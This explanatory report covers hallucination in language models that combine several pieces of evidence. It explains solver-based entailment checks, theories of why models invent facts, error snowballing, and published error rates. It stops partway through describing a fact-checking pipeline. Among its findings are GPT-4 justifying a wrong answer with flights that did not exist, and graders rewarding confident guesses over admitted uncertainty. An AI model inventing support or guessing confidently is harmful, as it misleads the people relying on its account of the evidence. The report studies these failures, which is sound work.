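# Hallucination when language models combine evidence, and what is gained and lost by using logic solvers instead

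## Combining evidence, and what it means for a conclusion to follow

Evidence aggregation means combining several pieces of evidence into one conclusion or verdict. Fact-checkers do it when they compare a politician's claim with a number of reports, and large language models (programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next word) can do it too. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes automated fact-checking as usually ending with a language model that reads several passages and returns a verdict. A model used this way is called an LLM judge, and in the paper's experiments it chooses one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence.

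The best-known problem with such models is hallucination. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu et al., 2025) traces the term to research on automatic summaries, where models wrote things that the source document did not contain. The term now covers almost any plausible-looking error. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) sorts hallucinations into eleven types in two categories: failures of factuality, where the output conflicts with the world, and failures of faithfulness, where it conflicts with its input or with itself. Faithfulness is what matters to someone who has supplied the evidence and wants to know what it shows. In this report, hallucination therefore means a stated fact that the evidence contradicts or does not support. A true statement can be a hallucination in this sense if the model got it from somewhere other than the evidence.

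One remedy is to translate the evidence into formal logic and let a solver, a program that works by fixed rules, draw the conclusion. How much this helps depends on which step in combining the evidence goes wrong, so we first need to separate the steps.

### Two documents and a pump

According to Document A, every pump made at the Leeds plant in March is recalled. According to Document B, pump 7 was made at the Leeds plant. Is pump 7 recalled?

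The documents do not show whether the recall applies, because the recall in document A depends on both the plant and the month, and document B gives only the plant.

Getting to that answer takes three steps. The reasoner first reads each source and extracts a fact about one pump and a rule with two conditions. It then works out the intermediate facts, which link the evidence to the conclusion. Here, they are that pump 7 meets the condition about the plant and that neither document gives its month. Finally, the reasoner draws the conclusion. A person with a notepad might keep these steps separate, but a language model that reasons in writing (researchers call this a chain of thought) runs them together in one paragraph. An LLM judge that returns only a label may not write down the intermediate facts at all.

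Now a wrong answer, of a kind that reads perfectly well:

> Pump 7 was made at the Leeds plant in March. Under Document A, every pump made at that plant in March is recalled. Pump 7 is therefore recalled.

The words "in March" appear in document A and fit the gap, but no document connects them to pump 7. The last sentence does follow from the two before it, which is why a quick reader accepts it.

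A reader cannot spot the error from the style of the explanation. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, compares two models from one provider on the same exam question. Their explanations have the same length, form and confident wording, but differ on a single anatomical fact, which decides the answer. When models in that study answered wrongly, they typically relied on a wrong premise and reasoned smoothly from it to the answer.

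### Three ways to get it wrong

"Made in March" is an invented fact, because the model added it without any support in the evidence. A model can reach the same wrong verdict in two other ways. It might misstate a fact that is in the evidence, for example by dropping the month and reporting that document A recalls every pump from the Leeds plant. Or it might quote both documents accurately and still conclude that pump 7 is recalled, which is an invalid inference.

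All three errors appear in real transcripts. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) had ten models reason step by step over supplied passages, and then had people label each step in 437 of the transcripts. A step passes if the passages directly support every claim in it, or if the claim validly follows from them. One model made almost exactly the pump error. It needed to know where the film director Mario Bava died, wrote that the passages did not give the place, and then settled on Rome because the film was Italian and the only Polish embassy in the passages was in Rome. Another model misstated a fact, reporting a Russian victory at the Battle of Borodino after reading a passage that stated the French won. A third read that almost all advances in genetic research raise ethical dilemmas and concluded that every advance does.

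The distinction between invalid inference and fabrication is not entirely sharp. Pham and colleagues group inferences that go beyond the evidence with outright fabrication, and the Bava case shows why, since the model did give a reason for Rome, though a bad one. Li and colleagues go further and count invalid inference as a type of hallucination, which they call logic-based. Keeping the two apart is useful here because the solver handles them differently. It always rejects an invalid inference, but it processes an invented fact already among the premises like any other premise.

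### Why a correct answer proves little

A verdict has three or four possible values, and many chains of reasoning lead to each of them, including some bad ones.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a child qualifies for a benefit if he is under 21 and lives with a parent. The question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023. The correct intermediate fact is that Charlie is at most 18. A model that writes "at most 15" has misstated his age but still correctly answers yes, because both numbers are below 21.

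Invention can go unnoticed in the same way. One of the models in *GRACE* had to name the main international airport in the city of a footballer's club. It wrote that the club is based in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and answered Stockholm Arlanda, which the answer key marks as right. Bromma is a district of Stockholm, but none of the supplied passages says so, and the model drew the fact from memory. On a question where its memory was out of date, the same step would have produced a wrong answer that looked equally well supported.

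Invalid inference is the hardest to spot. Suppose a model answers the pump question by saying that document A never mentions pump 7, so the documents do not settle the matter. The verdict and the stated fact are both correct, but the reasoning is invalid because a rule about every pump covers pump 7 without naming it. If document B included the month, the recall would apply to pump 7, but this model would still answer that nothing follows.

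Two studies found many such cases. In the human-labelled part of *GRACE*, 49.5% of the transcripts with at least one bad step still reached the right final answer. Pham and colleagues chose transcripts for this part on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases, not everyday use. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that in three small models, between 50% and 69% of correct answers came with reasoning that fell below its quality threshold, though a different threshold would change those numbers. Because a correct answer can come with bad reasoning, Pavlíček and colleagues do not take a correct label as proof of a valid finding, and they separately read a sample of the findings behind the labels.

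### Entailed, contradicted, undetermined

In the standard, strict sense, a conclusion follows from some premises, or the premises entail it, if it is true in every situation in which the premises are true. The premises contradict it if it is false in every such situation. If it is true in some and false in others, it is undetermined, which datasets label "neutral", "unknown" or "not enough information".

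This definition does not require true premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* points out that calling an argument valid leaves open whether its conclusion is true, since the premises may be false. The wrong answer about pump 7 follows validly from a premise that nobody supplied. The definition also requires more than premises that make the conclusion probable. If every swan seen so far was white and Smoothy is a swan, it is reasonable to bet that Smoothy is white, but Smoothy could still be black. Similarly, if the Leeds plant did most of its work in March, pump 7 is likely to be under recall, but that does not determine whether it is.

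Nobody can list every situation in which some premises are true, but there is a way round that. An argument fails only if it has a counterexample, a situation where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. So it is enough to look for one. Write P for all the premises together, H for the conclusion under test, ∧ for "and", and ¬ for "not". Then:

- P entails H if P ∧ ¬H cannot be true.
- P contradicts H if P ∧ H cannot be true.

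Logicians call a set of statements satisfiable if some situation makes all of them true at once, and unsatisfiable if none does. Both definitions can therefore be checked by testing satisfiability, and the two tests together have four possible outcomes.

| Is P ∧ H satisfiable? | Is P ∧ ¬H satisfiable? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | P entails H |
| no | yes | P contradicts H |
| yes | yes | H is undetermined |
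| no | no | P contradicts itself |

For the pump, P is documents A and B together and H is "pump 7 is recalled". P can be true and H false if pump 7 was made in Leeds in April and the manufacturer recalled only the March pumps. P and H can both be true if pump 7 was made in Leeds in March. Since each combination is satisfiable, H is undetermined. Adding the invented fact "pump 7 was made in March" to P rules out every situation in which pump 7 is not recalled, so the enlarged P entails H.

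In the bottom row of the table, the premises contradict each other. No situation makes them all true, so P ∧ ¬H is unsatisfiable for every H, and any conclusion would pass the entailment test. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same pair of tests, therefore also requires the premises to be satisfiable on their own.

### What a solver guarantees

A solver runs these tests. The most relevant kind here is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether logical formulas, including ones with arithmetic, can all be true together. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, a beginner's tutorial by Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), compares it to a powerful calculator and starts with a schoolbook puzzle. In 10 years Alice will be twice as old as Bob is now, and in 22 years Bob will be twice as old as Alice is now. Given these two equations, the solver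 returns "sat", for satisfiable, and a solution in which Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. If the equations had contradicted each other, it would have returned "unsat".

The same solver can check entailment. To find out whether Socrates must be mortal, Barrett and colleagues give it three statements: all humans are mortal, Socrates is a human, and Socrates is not mortal. The last is the negation of the conclusion they are testing. The solver returns "unsat", which means that no situation makes all three true, so it follows from the first two that Socrates is mortal. Replacing "human" and "mortal" with any two arbitrary names would give the same result, because the solver uses only the logical structure of the statements.

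After "sat", the solver can print the situation it found. For the pump, that would be an April pump outside the recall, so the user can see exactly which piece of information is missing. After "unsat", some solvers can print a proof that can be checked without trusting the solver's own code. A solver may also return "unknown", which means that it stopped without an answer, perhaps because it ran out of time. This does not show that the conclusion is "undetermined" by the premises. Some "unknowns" are unavoidable, since Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every set of logical formulas, what follows from it.

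A solver that works as designed is sound, meaning that it derives only conclusions that follow from its formal input. This is a much stronger property than a good test score, since it holds for inputs that nobody has tried yet. But a person or, often nowadays, a language model must first translate documents A and B into formulas, and soundness does not guarantee that the translation is accurate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, states that a proof is meaningful only if the formalisation is faithful to the claim a human wrote.

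According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model that translates ordinary instructions into rules may leave out a clause, add a rule with no basis in the text, or misrepresent a condition. In the pump example, the model could drop "in March" from document A or add a formula that dates pump 7 to March. In both cases the solver would report that the recall covers pump 7, and that conclusion would follow from the formulas it was given. These are the same misstated and invented facts as in the earlier examples, but here they enter during translation, before the solver runs.

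No program can fully close this gap, because the formula has to be compared with what the writer meant, and only the writer knows that, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out. A correct verdict does not close it either, because a wrong translation can produce the same verdict as a right one. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studies such translations. If a translator placed pump 7 in Hull instead of Leeds, for instance, the solver would still report the recall of pump 7 as undetermined, which happens to be the correct answer.

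Using a solver for the last step removes invented facts and invalid inferences from that step, whatever the subject and however long the chain of reasoning. But a solver can only evaluate what can be written as formulas, and any error in those formulas carries over to the result.

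## Why models invent or misstate facts while combining evidence

A model may make a false statement such as "Pump 7 was made at the Leeds plant in March" for several reasons, some better supported than others. One explanation is based on a theorem about how models learn from text. Others are based on experiments in which models fail to use facts that they state correctly when asked directly. Most accounts of what happens inside the model are still conjecture.

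### What training and grading reward

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) present the theorem in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They use "hallucination" to mean any plausible falsehood, whether or not the model was given evidence. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which assigns a probability to every string of text. They divide the plausible strings into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and generously assume that the training text contains no errors. The model's error rate, err, is the chance that a string it generates belongs to E.

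Now use the same model to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Half of the test statements come from the training text and half are random picks from E. A statement gets the label "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of statements that get the wrong label (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then:

> err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

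The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more possible errors than valid outputs. δ measures calibration as the gap between how often the model generates strings above the threshold and how often such strings occur in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

The factor of 2 arises because err_iiv is the average of the misclassification rates from the two halves of the test, while the model's error rate is at least about their sum, minus |V|/|E|. The first rate is the share of random errors from E that get the label "valid". Each of these has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model generates them at least as often as they turn up among random picks from E. The second rate is the share of the training text made up of valid strings that fall below the threshold. In a calibrated model, about the same share of the output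 falls below the threshold. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest is errors.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If 10% of birthday statements get the wrong label and calibration is perfect, at least 20% − 2/364, or about 19.5%, of the model's answers are wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues also prove a rough rule for such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

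An LLM judge chooses among a handful of verdicts, so |V|/|E| is no longer small and the bound is weak. A separate theorem covers multiple choice. When exactly one of C options is right, err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) · opt, where opt is the lowest mislabelling rate any model of the same family could reach. If a family of judges with four verdicts cannot get below 10% mislabelling, at least 15% of its verdicts must be wrong. The theorem links wrong verdicts to mislabelling, but it does not explain why a judge cannot tell a valid verdict from an invalid one.

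Sometimes a model misstates facts because it is bad at the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. More evidence would not have helped, since the word was already in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

The main theorem applies to calibrated base models, so its popular summary, "hallucination is inevitable", is too broad. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone can build a system that never hallucinates by connecting a database and a calculator and having it answer "I don't know" to everything else. Commercial models also go through post-training, a second stage that tunes their behaviour, which can undo the calibration the bound depends on.

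Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how models are graded. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating t in the instructions. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% confident.

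The arithmetic about scores is certain, but the claim that it keeps real models guessing is an inference from incentives. Kalai and colleagues do not train models under both rules to compare them. The claim is also harder to apply to the pump, because "The documents do not settle it" resembles "I don't know" but is a correct answer about the documents. It earns full marks on a test that has the label "not enough information", so any pressure to guess must come from other tests, where every question has a definite answer. Models may carry a habit of guessing from those tests over to judging evidence, but this is conjecture.

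### Associations that override the prompt

When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many language models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses this question to introduce a model of errors that do not come from missing knowledge.

In their account, a prompt first brings up a key, meaning a salient feature such as "50 metres" or "car wash". The key brings up a task, such as choosing transport by distance or getting a car cleaned, and the task leads to an answer. Many pairs of key k and task t compete. The probability of an answer y to a prompt z is a weighted sum over all of them:

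> P(y | z) = Σ P(k, t | z) · P(y | z; k, t)

The first factor is the weight of a pair, and the second is the chance of the answer given that pair. Hu and colleagues compare a correct pair, (k\*, t\*), with a shortcut pair, (k_s, t_s), that is more common in the training text. By their theorem, the odds of the shortcut answer over the correct one are at least roughly π(k_s, t_s) / π(k\*, t\*), where π is a pair's frequency in the training text. So if that text links short distances with walking ten times as often as it links car washes with driving, the odds of the model answering "walk" rather than "drive" should be at least ten to one.

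The theorem follows almost directly from strong assumptions. It assumes that only two keys and two tasks matter, that each pair almost never produces the other pair's answer, and that the shortcut is at least as confident in its answer as the correct pair is in its own. Most important, it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two keys or the two tasks. Bayes' rule normally multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. If the prior favours the shortcut by ten to one and the wording of the prompt favours the correct reading by twenty to one, the correct reading ends up favoured by two to one. The theorem assumes the wording favours neither, so the odds stay at ten to one for the shortcut.

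Hu and colleagues concede that they made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and that it suits keys that seldom appeared together in training. They also give a weaker, more plausible version, in which the prompt can shift the weights only by a limited factor, so a large enough imbalance still outweighs it. But nobody outside the companies that build commercial models can count pairs in their training text, so the frequency explanation remains a conjecture despite the theorem.

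The experiments are more informative than the theorem. In the first, Hu and colleagues paired scientists with very similar Wikipedia profiles and had Gemini write 2,925 questions, each with a description that fits both scientists followed by a decisive fact that rules one out. One version gave the model only the two names, so it had to recall the rest, while the other also included both profiles. Separate questions tested whether the model could state the decisive facts when asked only for those facts.

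| Model | Reasoning setting | Errors with names only | Errors with profiles supplied | Share of names-only errors where the model got both facts right separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | low | 23.9% | 0.2% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 6.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | off | 37.2% | 3.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | on | 10.6% | 0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 2.5% | 0% | 78.1% |
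| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 3.1% | 0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | low | 11.8% | 0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | high | 10.3% | 0% | 53.0% |

The main finding, in the last column, is that more than half of the errors in six of the eight settings concerned facts that the model could state when asked. Cases where the model got both facts wrong made up at most 5.5% of errors. Gemini's low error rate may be misleading because Gemini helped write the questions.

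The column for profiles matters more, though, to anyone who supplies evidence to a model. It shows that the errors almost vanished once the relevant facts were in the prompt.

Errors persisted in the second experiment, which has 500 everyday questions with two options each. The prompt contains everything specific to the situation, yet error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. In one question, a tester is waiting at a pad to check a trailer's brakes, and a model advised walking over without the trailer. Another question comes close to evidence aggregation. Payroll scans receipts, a toll agency requires the original receipt for a refund, and the user asks what to give payroll. The model chose the original, which the user needs for the refund.

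The experiments probably differ because a scientist's profile states the decisive fact outright, while the trailer question requires the reader to infer that a brake test needs the brakes to be present. Contracts also contain unstated premises of this sort. The questions also deliberately use word associations that point to the wrong option, so these rates do not measure how often models make mistakes in ordinary use.

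Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. GPT-5.2 at its high setting got 8.2% of those questions wrong, against 13.5% of the rest. This counts against the idea that models simply favour what they have seen most often, which would lead to more errors on those questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that the harmful associations are specific, such as those between a person and a prize or an institution. That may be right, but they did not measure it.

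A separate team, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also found that models can get a fact wrong while reasoning but state it correctly when asked separately. For *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, they collected wrong answers by two small Qwen3 models from a sample of 2,500 problems. A larger model located the faulty step in each and, if the step contained a factual error, rewrote it as a separate question. The small model then answered correctly in nearly 70% of the hallucinations. This figure probably somewhat overstates how often context interfered, because a second attempt at a question sometimes succeeds by chance.

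### Recall in several steps, seen from inside

None of these experiments shows why a model doesn't use a fact it can state. Interpretability researchers, who read and alter the activity inside a model, have studied the related problem of answering questions that require the model to recall one fact to find the next.

In the best-known case, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those of another state, the answer changed to that state's capital. So in this case the model forms and uses the intermediate fact without writing the word "Texas".

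When a question has more steps, models seem less likely to work through them in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B on questions with up to four steps. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the researchers recorded the earliest layer at which each fact could be read out. If the model worked through the steps in order, the linking facts should become readable before the answer. They found no reversal of this order on two-step questions. On four-step questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer became readable at about layer 4 on average, and the first linking fact only between layers 5 and 6.

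Liu and colleagues interpret the early answer as something like a hunch, which later layers may or may not confirm. For 2,508 of the longer questions, Llama3-8B could answer every single-step question involved, yet it still got 1,294 of the longer questions (52%) wrong. This is the same failure as with the scientists, in a model small enough for researchers to examine its layers. Forming an answer before it has the linking facts would help to explain the model's errors. But both models are small and old, and a model does not necessarily use a fact in the layer where researchers can read it.

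*Relation Before Entity* (2026) finds that the relation in a simple question ("capital of") and the entity (the country) start to control a model's output at different depths. Information can therefore be present well before it has any effect. The study's prompts need only one step of recall, so extending the finding to longer chains remains a suggestion.

All of this work concerns facts that models recall from memory. A judge reading documents A and B has the facts in its prompt and may well process them differently, so the Dallas result is weak evidence about that case. That result does give a reason to distrust a model's written explanation as a record of how it got its answer. If the answer can form before the linking facts do, the model may write those facts afterwards to fit the answer.

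### Filling a gap

Doctors use the word confabulation for false stories that patients produce to fill a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) apply the term to language models. When a model answers a question wrongly, they repeat the question in about ten other wordings, varying the instructions and sampling settings but adding no new information. They call the error a semantic illusion if any attempt gets the right answer, and a confabulation if every attempt is wrong and confident. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses doubt, they count the error as expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

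The name "semantic illusion" comes from the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two", although they know that it was Noah.

Kim and colleagues applied the test to trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Of the wrong answers, 62% were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. When they added an instruction inviting the model to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The effect is real, but these figures overstate it, because a question moves from confabulation to expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt in just one of many attempts. The result still fits the argument about grading, since models avoid many confident inventions when the prompt makes doubt an acceptable answer.

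The test measures only behaviour, so it cannot show why confabulations arise. Kim and colleagues state that their explanation, that the model lacks the relevant fact or cannot retrieve it, is a hypothesis. Their count of confabulations is also an upper limit, because the model might still answer correctly if given an eleventh wording.

No wording of the question about the pump can produce the month, because the documents do not contain it, but some wordings might still produce the correct verdict. A model that answers "not settled" to some versions of the question and "recalled" to others has a semantic illusion in this sense, and rewording the question is an easy way to check for one. A model that answers "recalled" every time has a more serious problem, and methods for reducing hallucination help less with it. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, even methods that bring in outside knowledge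 corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they detected.

The usual explanation for why models fill gaps in the evidence is that they learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a coherent story is more likely than one with a hole in it. For example, after "Pump 7 was made at the Leeds plant", adding "in March" makes the rest of the text follow smoothly. *MM-Snowball* (2026) reports similar behaviour in conversations about pictures. The experimenters ask why an object is running when the picture contains no such object, and then refer back to it as "it". Models tend to stay consistent with the conversation at the expense of the picture. The experiments show this behaviour, but the explanation that it comes from favouring likely text remains a plausible guess.

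### Early errors that carry forward

A model can also invent facts to support an answer it gave before working through the evidence. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 a list of twelve flights and asked whether a series of them led from one city to another. The correct answer was always no. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No", and after a wrong "Yes" they justified it by listing flights that did not exist. When asked about those flights in a new session with the same list, GPT-4 said they were not on it.

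Across this task and two others, about prime numbers and US senators, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern "hallucination snowballing", in which an early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. Asking the models to think step by step greatly reduced errors, but a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to more.

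Longer chains of reasoning are more likely to contain an error, even without snowballing. Suppose a conclusion needs five intermediate facts, and the model gets each right with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The probability that all five are right is 0.97⁵, or 86%. For ten facts it is 74%, and at 23 facts it drops below half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates that with accuracy p per step, the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. By this formula, raising p from 0.97 to 0.99 moves the 50% point from 23 steps to 69.

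The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is convenient but probably false. Snowballing, where one error makes later ones more likely, does not by itself change the result, because the chain already contains an error by then. If 0.97 is the chance of getting a fact right when all the earlier ones are right, the chance of getting every fact right is still 86%.

If 0.97 is instead each fact's average accuracy over many cases, clustered errors raise the share of chains that are entirely correct. That share reaches 97% if all the errors fall in the same few chains, as when one misreading of document A spoils every later step. It is lowest, at 85% (1 − 5 × 0.03), when no chain has more than one error. Independent errors give about 86%, which is close to the worst case for a chain this short.

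A model's accuracy on each step can fall as a task gets longer. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, and at every turn the model looks up one word and adds its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn but made an error in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Its accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew.

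To separate the effect of length from that of past mistakes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 still fell somewhat for the smaller models, but hardly at all for the largest. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, and more errors lowered it more, even in the largest models. But Qwen3 models set to reason at length before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that they did not look back at those answers, which would help less in a task where later steps depend on earlier results.

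This does not show that reasoning models hallucinate less in general. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes that question as open. Models post-trained with both worked examples and reinforcement learning seem to hallucinate less, while those post-trained with only one tend to hallucinate more.

Later work has measured snowballing in ordinary prose. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked successive claims in long factual answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim as when it followed a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Some of this association may arise because neighbouring claims can share an obscure subtopic, which makes both hard to get right.

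Chakrabarti therefore also tested an intervention, in which a stronger model ran alongside a weaker one and steered it away from words on which the two disagreed unusually sharply. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%, which is decent evidence of a causal effect. However, the paper's title is too strong. Errors cluster more in the larger models, but those models make fewer errors. On one test, the share of supported claims rose from 37% in the smallest model to 65% in the one with 8 billion parameters.

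A false statement in the prompt can make a model's answers less accurate, whoever wrote it. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on science and programming questions, placing either a true or a false statement before each question. Accuracy was on average 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statement than with the true one, and 16.9 points lower for GPT-5.2. Models seldom identified the false statement, corrected it and reached the right answer. The difference somewhat overstates the harm, because it also includes any help the true statement gave.

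When each model in a chain works from the previous model's text, the invented fact also changes form. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tracks false figures through a four-stage pipeline, where they start as bare numbers and become conclusions in an approved report. Of these errors, 23.7% get past every check. Checks at each handover, with the same tools as a check at the end, reduced the share that survived by 42.2 percentage points. The first of these checks alone caught 75.4%, when each error was still a number that a program could compare with a reference value. An invented month of manufacture is just as easy to catch while it is listed among the facts about pump 7, but it can no longer be checked once the only remaining text is "pump 7 is recalled".

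## How often models err when they combine evidence

Published error rates when models combine several sources range from under 10% to 75%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each study counts as an error.

### Summaries of several documents

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to summarise what sets of two to ten documents said about a given subtopic. The documents were news articles and conversations from a dataset that lists the separate points in each one. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to compare every point in a summary with that list, and counted any point without a match as hallucinated. By this measure, hallucinations made up as much as 45% of the news summaries and 75% of the conversation summaries.

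Belem and colleagues manually reviewed more than 700 of the points and found that most of the errors were off the subtopic, repetitive, or so generic that they only paraphrased the topic. Even a sentence copied accurately from a document counts as hallucinated if it concerns the wrong subtopic, so the models did not necessarily make up three quarters of what they wrote.

With ten documents instead of two, the hallucination rate changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, though it rose by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the summaries left out more of the relevant points as the number of documents grew.

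Another test in the same study measures invention more directly. Belem and colleagues asked the models for a summary on a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told them to write "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%.

*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested three commercial tools on questions about one collection of documents and found at least one hallucination in 12 of the 40 answers. This newer figure, 30%, is a share of answers instead of points. Hallucinations appeared in 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, which attaches explicit citations to its answers. Citations may well help, but with only 15 answers each from ChatGPT and NotebookLM, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

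Researchers also disagree about whether added content is an error at all. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) points out that checking a summary against the source alone penalises human writers, who often add background on purpose. Earlier studies that used this kind of check rated models as more faithful than people, while this one gave human summaries higher factuality scores. The source-only check is stricter and matches this report's definition of hallucination.

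### Research reports

"Deep research" agents search the web, read many sources and write a long report. Evaluations of these reports, such as *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), commonly pair each claim with the source it cites and count the pairs in which the source fully supports the claim. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) object that this method ignores claims without a citation, which are often the ones the agent put together from several documents. The method therefore leaves many of the claims that combine evidence unchecked.

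Human experts are not a reliable substitute. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to propose research questions in fields where they had published, then gave them reports on those questions to check. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. For four in five of these tests, the researchers took a real sentence and inserted a typical model error, such as reversing cause and effect or merging two separate facts into a misleading one.

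The experts labelled 60.8% of the hidden tests correctly. They must have mislabelled at least 24% of the faulty claims, even if they got every sound claim wrong. They did far better when a model challenged an existing label with evidence and they decided whether the label or the challenge was better supported. After four rounds of this, 90.9% of the labels on the hidden tests were correct.

These percentages describe the people checking the reports, so they do not show how many claims in a typical report are false. But they are a reason to distrust any estimate of that number based on one expert reading each claim once.

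### Counting across long inputs

Tasks with a numerical answer avoid this problem because a program can mark them. For *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) joined many short texts into one long input and asked questions about the whole, such as which label is most common or whether a label became more common after a certain date. Each text is easy to label, for instance as positive or negative. A second set of questions uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show whose fans recorded its dice rolls and spells by hand.

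Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a long novel. They had difficulty finding the relevant texts and combining the labels, but they could label the individual texts almost perfectly. When the researchers removed every text that two modest models both mislabeled, this removed at most 0.635% of any dataset.

An answer that misses the correct count by d earns 0.75^d of a mark, so being off by three still earns 0.42. Models lose some marks for giving no answer rather than for stating something false. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than random guessing on the joined texts, mainly because it often ran out of space while labelling them one by one. It gave no answer in 56% of the 2,400 transcripts the researchers examined.

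Later results are better, but well short of perfect. *TrajLong* (2026) reports average scores on the joined texts of 78.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, 68.0% for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.2% for Qwen3-14B. Gemini's score rises to 91.0% when only the best of three attempts counts, so many of its errors do not recur on every attempt. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) still says that frontier models have not saturated the test, but the frontier model it evaluates is GPT-5.4, and newer ones may do better.

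Bertsch and colleagues acknowledge that an easy way to do much better on the joined texts is to have a model label each text separately and an ordinary program count the labels. A solver pipeline divides the work in the same way, with the model reading and a program combining. Separate labeling and counting is harder to apply to the show transcripts because the same spell may come up in conversation for many turns, or again much later, and a program cannot tell which mentions belong together.

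### Three hundred claims on fixed evidence

Pavlíček and colleagues ran the most tightly controlled of these comparisons. They took 300 real claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset built from the work of professional fact-checkers, and prepared a packet of usually eight passages for each claim. Some passages were the answers that annotators had recorded for that claim, and the rest came from other claims on similar topics. Every system read the same packet and none could search for more. The sample had 105 supported claims, 105 refuted ones, 45 with not enough information and 45 with conflicting evidence, so a system that always gave the same answer would score at most 35%.

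The simplest system was a single judge. Another asked the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. The third, which the researchers call a Tribunal, splits the job into roles:

1. Two model calls each propose findings for or against the claim and quote passages to back them.
2. Code checks that the quotations really appear in the packet.
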